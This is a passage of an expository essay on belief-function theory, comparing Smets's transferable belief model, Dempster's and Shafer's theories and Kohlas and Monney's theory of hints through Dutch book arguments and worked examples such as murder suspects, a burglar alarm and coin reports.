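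The agent's price for Mary also depends on what it expects to hear. It would ask 1/2 if it expected no news and 3/8 if it expected to learn whether Peter did it, though its evidence about the murder is the same in both cases. If Smets's defence took this form, it blocks the Dutch book, but the agent's prices no longer match the chances it knows.

Zhou and Feng accept Snow's conclusion and attribute the sure loss to the separation of betting from believing. Their extension adds a prior probability over the answers, and they prove that the agent then gets the same prices whether it conditions before or after turning its masses into probabilities. With an even prior between the two men, the refundable ticket on Mary and an ordinary ticket bought after the alibi both cost 2/3. This removes the Dutch book and the dependence on the betting frame, but only for an agent who has a prior.

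### Does a loss over time show irrationality?

Howson (1992), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, credits the philosopher Ian Hacking with observing that changing your mind does not in itself expose you to a Dutch book. However you arrive at your new beliefs, if they form a probability, no set of bets at the new prices loses for sure. To exploit a change in your beliefs, the bookmaker needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how your prices will respond to each possible piece of news.

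*The (Relevant) Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2021) contains proofs that a bettor who announces any strategy other than Bayesian conditioning can face a Dutch book, and that one who announces Bayesian conditioning cannot. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen noted that a bettor can avoid the danger by not announcing a strategy. That is difficult for a user of the transferable belief model, because Dempster's conditioning is a published rule. The user can still hide the masses and the betting frame, which makes a Dutch book harder to construct.

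The philosopher Patrick Maher objected that a sensible bettor will foresee the Dutch book and refuse the first bet. Skyrms (1993) answers that the argument for conditioning holds even under a stricter definition of a Dutch book that allows for such foresight. The Mr Jones case helps to explain why. Suppose the bookmaker will offer to buy a ticket on Mary for 1/2 after an alibi, whatever the agent does now, and the agent knows it will sell. At its present prices, the agent loses 3/4 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/8 on average from that sale, whether or not it buys the refundable ticket. Refusing the refundable ticket helps only if the bookmaker then withdraws the later offer.

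Some philosophers think that a loss over time doesn't prove you are irrational. Suppose you know that after a few glasses of wine tonight you will be too confident about driving home. A bookmaker who also knows this can profit from the difference between your prices now and your prices tonight. You are not irrational now, since you are right about the road and about yourself. This example doesn't help Smets, because only your later prices are at fault in it, whereas he holds that a rational agent should quote the prices both before and after the news.

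Smets has a better reply, which uses the distinction between belief and betting. The mass on Mary is 0.5 before and after the alibi, and the whole loss comes from the even split between Peter and Paul, which the agent never believed. A similar reply works for the prisoners' case. Without normalisation, the belief that Art is the victim stays at 1/3 after the guard's answer, with another 1/3 on the empty set. The figure becomes 1/2 only when the pignistic formula divides by 1 − m(∅). If a sure loss matters because it reveals inconsistent opinions, as many defenders of the argument say, then Smets can claim that his agent's opinions are consistent and only its betting prices have changed.

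But Smets appeals to coherent betting to justify the pignistic level. If avoiding a sure loss is a good enough reason to adopt a probability today, he needs to explain why it isn't also a reason to keep tomorrow's probability consistent with today's.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* treats it as an open question what sort of problem a sure loss is. One answer, from Mahtani's (2015) *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, would give Smets the explanation he needs. Mahtani compares a Dutch book to a contradiction in logic, so that you are incoherent only if you would accept bets that lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. The argument for the probability axioms passes this test, but the argument for Reflection, van Fraassen's principle that your present opinion should agree with the opinions you expect to hold later, does not. Mahtani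 leaves open whether there is a successful argument for conditioning. On this account, someone can consistently insist on a probability at each moment and still doubt that bets over time prove anything.

The conflict between earlier and later prices also affects people who don't bet. Suppose the police in the Mr Jones case can follow only one suspect, and letting Paul escape would be 1.5 times as bad as letting Mary escape. They will soon learn whether Peter did it, and they want a plan for the case in which he didn't. By their present probabilities, the expected loss is 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375 if they follow Mary and 0.5 if they follow Paul, so they plan to follow Mary. When the alibi arrives, the probabilities become 1/2 each and the expected losses become 0.75 and 0.5, so they follow Paul instead, although they have learned only what the plan already assumed. Before the news, they would have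 paid to make the plan binding on themselves.

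## The theory of hints and the choice among the three models

Several of the difficulties so far arise because Smets dropped the probability over ways of reading the evidence. Without it, users of his model have no agreed definition of distinct evidence, no probability to condition when sources contradict each other, and only bets to fix what a mass means. Jürg Kohlas and Paul-André Monney, of the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, kept that probability. Their theory of hints uses Dempster's structure and gives the same masses in the case of Ann, Ben and Carl, but it derives them from the probability over readings.

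### The parts of a hint

A hint concerns a question and has four parts:

- Ω, the possible answers, exactly one of which is correct
- X, the possible interpretations of the evidence, exactly one of which is correct
- P, a probability over the interpretations
- Γ, a rule that gives, for each interpretation x, the set Γ(x) of answers that it allows

An interpretation supports a hypothesis H if every answer it allows lies in H. The *degree of support* of H is the total probability of the interpretations that support it, and its plausibility is the total probability of those that allow at least one answer in H. The mass on a set A is the total probability of the interpretations for which Γ(x) is exactly A. These definitions match Dempster's lower and upper probabilities, so the degree of support is the same function as bel. Smets says Kohlas and Monney preferred the word "support" because "belief"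 sounds personal and subjective. Their book, *A mathematical theory of hints* (1995), applies the theory to statistical inference, diagnosis, systems that change over time, and reasoning about time and space.

Kohlas and Monney (2013), in *Probabilistic Assumption-Based Reasoning*, a 1993 conference paper, use the example of a burglar alarm. The alarm works with probability 0.95. Independently, there is a 0.01 probability that some trigger other than a burglar, such as an earthquake, is present. A burglar or another trigger will set off a working alarm, and the alarm never sounds without one of them.

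You hear the alarm. If there is no other trigger, there must be a burglar. If there is another trigger, there may or may not be a burglar. The support for a burglary is therefore the probability that there is no other trigger, 0.99.

If the alarm stays silent, you can rule out the interpretation that it works and there is an earthquake, which had a probability of 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. You then condition P on the remaining interpretations. If the alarm is broken, its silence supports neither burglary nor no burglary. If it works and there is no earthquake, which had a probability of 0.9405, its silence implies that there is no burglary. "No burglary" therefore gets a support of 0.9405/0.9905, or about 0.9495.

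The 0.99 looks far too high if you know that burglaries are rare. Suppose one happens on one night in 10,000. Monney (2013), in *Support and Plausibility Degrees in Generalized Functional Models*, treats a prior probability as another hint, in which each interpretation allows exactly one answer. When the alarm sounds, you can rule out "no burglar and no other trigger", which had a probability of about 0.99. The remaining probability is about 0.0101, of which burglary accounts for 0.0001, or about 1%. Monney states that combining a prior in this way always gives the same result as Bayes' theorem. The 0.99 is therefore the answer for someone with no idea how common burglaries are, and most householders have some idea.

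### The murder case as three hints

The witness in the case of Ann, Ben and Carl gives a hint with two interpretations. He is sound with probability 0.7, in which case only Ben and Carl remain possible, or unsound with probability 0.3, in which case all three do. The evidence of the blond hair is sound with probability 0.6, in which case only Ann and Carl remain possible, or unsound with probability 0.4, in which case all three do.

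To combine the hints, you pair their interpretations. If the sources are sound or unsound independently of each other, you multiply the probabilities. Both are sound with probability 0.42, and in that case only Carl remains possible. The probability is 0.28 that only the witness is sound, 0.18 that only the hair is, and 0.12 that neither is. The conjunctive rule gave the same masses, but here they follow from the definition of independence in probability theory.

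The informer, who names Ann, is sound with probability 0.5. Adding him makes eight interpretations.

| Witness | Hair | Informer | Probability | Answers allowed | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | sound | sound | 0.21 | none | removed |
| sound | sound | unsound | 0.21 | Carl | 0.323 |
| sound | unsound | sound | 0.14 | none | removed |
| sound | unsound | unsound | 0.14 | Ben, Carl | 0.215 |
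| unsound | sound | sound | 0.09 | Ann | 0.138 |
| unsound | sound | unsound | 0.09 | Ann, Carl | 0.138 |
| unsound | unsound | sound | 0.06 | Ann | 0.092 |
| unsound | unsound | unsound | 0.06 | all three | 0.092 |

Two interpretations allow no answer. Since one of the suspects did it, neither can be correct, and you condition P on the other six, which have a total probability of 0.65. Carl's support becomes 0.21/0.65, or about 0.32, and Ann's becomes 0.15/0.65, or about 0.23. Normalisation is thus ordinary conditioning on the fact that the witness and the informer cannot both be sound.

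As with the two boiler gauges, conditioning also changes how far you trust each source. The probability that the witness is sound falls from 0.70 to 0.54, and the informer's falls from 0.50 to 0.23. The probability for the hair stays at 0.60 because the hair plays no part in the contradiction. You can't get these figures from the masses alone, since they don't record which source was sound.

Kohlas and Monney call the structure before conditioning a *quasi-hint*. The 0.35 it assigns to impossible interpretations is Smets's m(∅). Kohlas and Monney argue that conditioning must always come before computing support, because an impossible interpretation lends no credibility to anything. Smets keeps the 0.35 as a warning. A user of hints can report it too, so the two sides disagree more about what the final answer should be than about the arithmetic.

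With s uncertain assumptions there are 2ˢ combinations, so Kohlas and Monney search for the shortest arguments instead of listing every combination. The shortest argument for Carl is that the witness and the hair are sound, and the shortest contradiction is that the witness and the informer are sound. The probability that at least one of these holds is 0.42 + 0.35 − 0.21 = 0.56. Subtracting the contradiction's probability and rescaling gives (0.56 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35), which is again 0.32. A juror can check these arguments without seeing any masses.

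The conditioning is only as reliable as the lists of answers and interpretations. In Zadeh's example of the two doctors, the list of interpretations is too short. Building a hint for either doctor reveals that no interpretation covers the case in which the doctor is wrong. Adding an interpretation that allows every diagnosis amounts to discounting, but you reach it by asking how the evidence might have misled you.

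### Sources that fail together

The theory of hints also covers dependent sources, because a probability over pairs of interpretations need not be a product. Suppose the witness himself handed in the hair, and you think the hair is worthless if he is unsound. You still trust the witness to degree 0.7 and the hair to degree 0.6, but you now give probability 0 to the hair being sound when the witness is not. The last column below shows the opposite extreme, in which the two are sound together as rarely as those figures permit.

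| Interpretation | Answers allowed | Independent | Hair depends on the witness | As little overlap as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | Carl | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Only the witness sound | Ben, Carl | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Only the hair sound | Ann, Carl | 0.18 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Neither sound | all three | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0 |

The support for Carl can lie anywhere between 0.30 and 0.60, depending on how likely the sources are to fail together. Ann's plausibility is 0.30 and Ben's is 0.40 in every column. The cautious rule would give Carl 0.42 in all three cases.

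Duplicate statements need no special rule either. If a clerk files the witness's statement twice, the two copies are sound or unsound together, so "a man" keeps its support of 0.7. You often won't know the joint probability, but you at least know that you need to find out how often the two sources fail together.

### Equal chances from different mechanisms

Monney uses an example to explain a problem with Smets's generalised Bayesian theorem. In every round, Peter tosses a red coin and a blue coin and tells Paul the result of one of them, always the same one. Paul wants to know which coin Peter is reporting.

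Suppose both coins are fair and Peter says "heads". If both coins landed heads, Paul can't tell which one Peter is reporting. If red landed heads and blue tails, Peter must be reporting red, and in the reverse case he must be reporting blue. The coins can't both have landed tails. Each of the three remaining interpretations has a probability of 1/3, so "red" and "blue" each get a support of 1/3.

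Smets's theorem gives the same result after normalisation. "Heads" has a plausibility of 0.5 under either hypothesis, so the theorem puts 0.25 on each subset of {red, blue}. The 0.25 on the empty set corresponds to both coins landing tails. The formulas agree for biased coins too.

Suppose Peter tosses a single fair coin and always reports the result, and Paul wants to know whether Peter is sitting or standing. The report "heads" again has a chance of 0.5 under either hypothesis. But after the report, the only interpretation left is that the coin landed heads, which allows both answers, so the hint is correctly vacuous.

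The theorem uses only the chances of the report under each hypothesis, so it can't distinguish the two situations and always treats the hypotheses as if each had its own coin. This is why an irrelevant coin toss produced belief where there had been none in the earlier example. Monney points out that different mechanisms can share the same conditional chances, and he counts his approach's ability to tell them apart as an advantage.

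A Bayesian will still object to the two-coin result. After ten reports, "red" and "blue" each have a support of almost 0.5, although any sequence of reports is equally likely from either coin. Under the hint, this happens because it is nearly certain that only one coin's results match all ten reports, and it could be either coin. Readers can examine this reason and reject it, whereas the theorem alone gives them no reason to examine.

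### What the masses leave out

Many hints can lead to the same masses. Suppose the witness may have seen the killer (probability 0.4), may only have heard a man's voice (0.3), or may be unsound (0.3). The masses are still 0.7 on {Ben, Carl} and 0.3 on Ω. If you then learn that it was too dark to see anyone, you remove the 0.4 from the hint and rescale, which reduces the support for "a man" to 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Someone who kept only the masses would have to go back to the evidence, as Smets did in the case of the soldiers after the news that the officer had not picked soldier 3.

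Pouly (2011), in *Generalized Information Theory for Hints*, uses the difference between hints and masses to measure uncertainty. An earlier measure takes the largest entropy of any probability distribution between belief and plausibility. It is hard to compute and reacts little to evidence. For example, a witness with a reliability of 2/3 leaves it at its value for total ignorance, because one third for each suspect still fits the testimony. Pouly's measure for a hint is

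−Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log |Γ(x)|,

where both sums run over the interpretations and |Γ(x)| is the number of answers that x allows. The first sum measures your uncertainty about the interpretation, and the second your uncertainty about the answer once you know the interpretation. With logarithms to base 2, the witness with two interpretations scores 2.06, and the one who may have seen or only heard the killer scores 2.75, though their masses are identical.

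The score is 1.58 before any testimony, so hearing a witness you mostly trust raises it. Because the score includes your doubts about the witness as well as about the killer, it is a poor guide to how much you have learned about the killer alone.

Pouly derives this formula by treating the answers that an interpretation allows as equally likely. The resulting probabilities are exactly Smets's BetP. In the theory of hints, the pignistic probability is thus an ordinary probability that depends on this one added assumption of indifference.

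The entropy of BetP depends only on the masses. Researchers proposed it in 2006 as a measure of uncertainty and claimed to prove that the uncertainty about a two-part question never exceeds the sum for its parts. A counterexample refuted this in 2008. The proof had assumed that narrowing the question before or after converting the masses gives the same betting probabilities, which is false for the same reason that BetP depends on the betting frame. Pouly's measure does satisfy the bound, because a hint retains the interpretations. Pouly, Ryan and Kohlas (2013) published the theory under the same title.

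### What Smets's model covers and hints do not

A hint needs interpretations with probabilities, and much evidence comes without them. After a few minutes with a patient, a doctor may feel that the trouble is in the heart or the lungs and put a mass of 0.6 on the pair. You can always write this as a hint with the interpretations "the feeling is sound" and "the feeling is unsound", but "sound" then means only that the 0.6 applies. If a blood test later contradicts the doctor, conditioning lowers the probability that the feeling is sound, even though nobody can say what else that event means.

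The main advantage of Smets's model is that the user can take the 0.6 as given. But the user then has less basis for judging whether the doctor's feeling and the blood test are distinct evidence, or for explaining why the number is 0.6 and not 0.5.

Hints reduce the second difficulty but do not remove it. The witness's 0.7 is now the probability that he is sound, which is clearer than a part of belief, but someone still has to choose the number. Without a record of similar witnesses, that choice is as subjective as assigning a mass.

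Hints do not settle the dispute about conditioning either. In the Mr Jones case, the interpretations are heads and tails, each with probability 0.5. Peter's alibi is consistent with both, since heads still allows Paul, so P does not change and Mary's support stays at 0.5. Levi's objection therefore applies directly to hints, and Kohlas and Monney cannot use Smets's answer to it. They can reply only that nobody has supplied a probability for Big Boss's choice between the men, and that they will include it as another hint if somebody does.

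### Kohlas on the relation between the theories

In their 1994 survey, also called *Theory of Evidence*, Kohlas and Monney describe the several forms of the theory as "distinct but more or less equivalent" rather than as rivals. In the probabilistic form, evidence supplies more or less probable arguments, and a degree of support is the reliability with which you can derive a hypothesis from them. Other forms start from belief functions or from masses, and the survey says that these aim to extend probability theory. Smets and Kennes rejected that description of their own model.

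Kohlas (1995), in *Mathematical Foundations of Evidence Theory*, describes evidence theory as reasoning with uncertain arguments. You look for arguments for and against each hypothesis and weigh them by how likely they are to hold. Smets noted that this is close to Pearl's probability of provability.

The description "more or less equivalent" is fair for the formulas on a finite frame. It overstates the similarity once new information about the sources arrives, because only someone who kept the interpretations can use that information.

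Kohlas later moved further from masses. His *Algebras of Information* (2017) replaces sets of answers with elements of an *information algebra*, a system in which you can combine two pieces of information or extract the part of one that bears on a narrower question. A hint then assigns a piece of information to each interpretation. Masses are enough only when an uncertain piece of information can take finitely many forms, so Kohlas concludes that they cannot keep the basic role they have in the classical theory. Smets did not accept that masses belong only to finite problems, and one of the last papers on his list extends belief functions to the real numbers.

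Kohlas's *Probabilistic Argumentation and Information Algebras of Probability Potentials* (2018) presents systems of uncertain arguments as an alternative to Bayesian networks, which represent a problem as variables linked by conditional probabilities. His systems also work when a problem is not expressed as a set of variables. *Information algebras of coherent sets of gambles in general possibility spaces* (2021) applies information algebras to imprecise probability, where a set of acceptable bets describes an agent's opinion.

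### The four theories side by side

| | Dempster | Shafer's 1976 book | Hints | Smets's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Circumstances and the answers each allows | Degrees of belief on the frame | A question, and interpretations of the evidence | Masses on the frame |
| Probability assumed | Over the circumstances | None (his later coded messages compare evidence with known chances) | Over the interpretations | None |
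| Normalisation | Conditional probability | Part of the rule of combination | Conditional probability, since one interpretation must be correct | Only when you bet, or when you are sure the list is complete and the evidence reliable |
| Independence | Product of probabilities | Intuitive judgement that the evidence is distinct | Product of probabilities, or a joint probability for dependent sources | Distinct evidence, with no agreed definition |
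| Conditioning | Dempster's, with rescaling | Dempster's, with rescaling | Remove interpretations that the news excludes, then rescale | Dempster's, without rescaling |
| Decision rule | None in the 1967 theory | None in the book (a separate paper uses weighted goals) | None of its own, though BetP follows from indifference within each interpretation | BetP on the betting frame, then expected utility |

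In the case of Ann, Ben and Carl, the only difference is whether you rescale the numbers after adding the informer. The betting probabilities are the same either way, because BetP rescales the numbers. The choice of theory therefore makes no difference to many decisions.

### Questions that help with the choice

Smets preferred real problems to puzzles as tests, and he cites Appriou's work on recognising missiles, where belief functions were less affected by wrong assumptions than a probabilistic method was. Such a test compares belief functions with probability, so it can't distinguish hints from Smets's model when both lead to the same masses. The choice then depends on what you know about your evidence and how you will use it.

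If a probability for the answers is available before the evidence arrives, Bayes' theorem is the simplest way to use it. With a known burglary rate, for example, Bayes' theorem, hints and Smets's model all give about a 1% chance of a burglar when the alarm sounds.

If you think that a definite probability over the answers exists, but you know it only in part, none of the four theories suits you. It is better to work with the whole family of probabilities, as Smets himself advised. For example, if you believe that Big Boss had a definite tendency to pick Peter, Mary's probability after the alibi could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, but all four theories give only 0.5.

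The theory of hints is the most informative of the three models when you can say how the evidence might have arisen and how probable each way is. In Monney's example, Jessica gets a negative result from a pregnancy test that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the woman taking it is pregnant. A wrong result implies the opposite answer, unlike an unreliable witness's testimony, so "not pregnant" gets a support of 0.9 and "pregnant" 0.1, leaving no probability uncommitted. If a second test is also negative and the tests err independently, the support for "not pregnant" rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. If a medical condition would mislead both tests in the same way, it stays at 0.9. Dempster's original theory gives the same numbers, and a statistician working with a sampling model may prefer it because Dempster designed it for such data.

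Shafer's approach fits evidence that concerns a single event but resembles evidence whose reliability is known. When Betty tells him about the fallen tree, he can compare her statement with a coded message that has a 0.9 chance of being informative, without claiming to know how often trees fall on cars.

Smets's model is most useful when the evidence is a judgement with no mechanism that you could describe. In De Smet's tests of Denœux's program for classifying patients, the mass that each old record put on its set of classes was 1 − a·d, or zero if that was negative, where d is the distance between the old patient and the new one and a is a positive number. No event has this probability, and nobody estimated it as one. The number is justified by how well the program classifies. Smets also applied his model to pooling experts' opinions of a candidate, where it would be hard to list the ways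 each expert might be wrong.

When both men in the first murder case turn out to have alibis, Smets's model keeps mass on the empty set as a sign that the true answer may be missing from your list. Conditioning a hint removes this mass, but you can see the same sign in a quasi-hint before conditioning it.

If you have to bet both before and after the news, the Dutch book from the Mr Jones case also works against a user of hints who bets with BetP. The simplest protection is to choose a prior at the start and keep it, but then you no longer need either theory to tell you how to bet.
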